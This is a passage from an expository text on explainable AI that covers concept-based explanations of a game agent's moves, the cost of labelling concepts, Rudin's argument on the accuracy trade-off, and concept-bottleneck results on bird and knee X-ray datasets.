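| State | Skeleton on left | Left door closed | On ladder | Moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state 1 | no | yes | no | works |
| Earlier state 2 | no | no | yes | works |
| Current state | yes | yes | no | fails |

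The closed door cannot be the obstacle, because moving left worked with the door closed in state 1. State 1 also shows that the player doesn't have to be on a ladder. Only the skeleton remains, so the answer is "Moving left fails when there is a skeleton on the left."

If the user's plan is possible but has a higher cost than the agent's, the program looks for a small set of concepts that give an action a high cost. Suppose the agent's plan costs 8 and the user's has five moves, three of them on a ladder. If a move on a ladder always costs at least 3 and any other move at least 1, the user's plan costs at least 11, which is more than the agent's. The program can give this reason without working out the exact cost of every move.

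The program can mistake a coincidence for a precondition if it has tried too few states, and a concept classifier can be wrong. *Bridging the Gap* therefore includes a version that estimates how likely each explanation is to be true. It also allows combined concepts, such as "the door is open or the player has the key". But some preconditions may not be expressible in the user's concepts, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* warns that this is more likely in complex environments.

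A larger problem is that the answer may explain only the task, not the agent. The skeleton does make moving left fail, but the program learned this from the game and would give the same answer about any agent that had gone right. This agent might go right from that spot whether or not a skeleton is there. The answer would then be a justification in Hendricks and colleagues' sense, since it would describe the situation correctly but not how the agent chose its move.

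An explanation of a planner's choice gives the planner's actual reason, because the planner searches the same preconditions and costs that the explanation cites. For a trained network, researchers have to test whether the explanation matches the agent's reason. They could remove the skeleton, make moving left the better choice, and see whether the agent changes direction. If it still goes right, the skeleton was probably not its reason. Many users will not mind a mismatch, since someone who asks "why not left?" may only want to know whether left was a good idea. But an engineer who has to predict what the agent will do in a new level needs the agent's own reason. Model reconciliation, which corrects a user's beliefs until a plan makes sense, may also fail to give that reason when the plan comes from an opaque agent.

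### The cost of labelling concepts

All methods that use named concepts need someone to supply the names, and most need labelled examples. The bird dataset began with 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million judgements. Crowdworkers could make these judgements, though not very reliably. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a set of chest X-rays with 13 concepts. Anyone can spot some of these concepts, such as a fracture, but others need a nurse or physician, and still others need a radiologist.

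Good concepts can partly offset this burden. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential bottleneck matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. Language and image models can also propose concepts and label them automatically, but Marra and colleagues caution that the resulting network may inherit any mismatch between concept names and meanings from those models.

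### Rudin and the accuracy dispute

The usual objection to building a higher-level model into a network is that it reduces the network's accuracy. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept that there is a trade-off between performance and transparency, but add that understanding a system can help people correct it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the same year that there is no such trade-off in general. She pointed out that simple models often match complex ones when the inputs already have meaningful names. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used. She accepted that good interpretable models can take more work to build, but thought the work was worth it for high-stakes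 decisions.

Some results with concept bottlenecks support her. On the knee X-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks had slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one type of place during training and another during testing. The ordinary network then identified 37 per cent of the birds correctly, and the joint bottleneck 52 per cent.

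Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the case where every relationship is linear. With d inputs, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, they compare how far each model's error exceeds the unavoidable minimum when there is a lot of training data:

excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and noise of 0.1 in the concepts and 1 in the label, the ratio is at most 0.2/1.1, or about 18 per cent. So a bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and people can label them more consistently than the final answer. The formula also assumes that the concepts contain everything the label depends on.

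Photographs often violate that assumption, and the best replies to Rudin come from results on them. The joint bottleneck was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on the original bird photographs, and part of its accuracy may have come from leakage. In the audit, restricting each score to a small patch reduced species accuracy from 72 to 43 per cent. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that bottlenecks with automatically generated concepts still tend to perform worse than opaque networks. Rudin is right that the trade-off is not a general law, but these results suggest that it exists when the inputs are pixels and the list of concepts is incomplete.

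### How many concepts people can use

Adding concepts makes the list more complete, but people can only use so many. After their user study, Ramaswamy and colleagues put the practical limit at 32 or fewer. The bird bottleneck has 112 concepts and 200 species, so a linear f has 22,400 weights. Grouping the concepts helps, because the 112 concepts are answers to 28 questions, such as what colour the wing is. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* reduces the burden further by having a program choose which of these questions to ask.

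Shortening the list inside the network can reduce accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the number of concepts for the birds, accuracy fell most in the bottlenecks that restrict leakage. The other bottlenecks presumably stayed accurate by encoding the missing information in the remaining scores. A designer who wants short explanations may therefore do better to keep all 112 concepts in the network and have the generator mention only those that distinguish the albatross from the foil.
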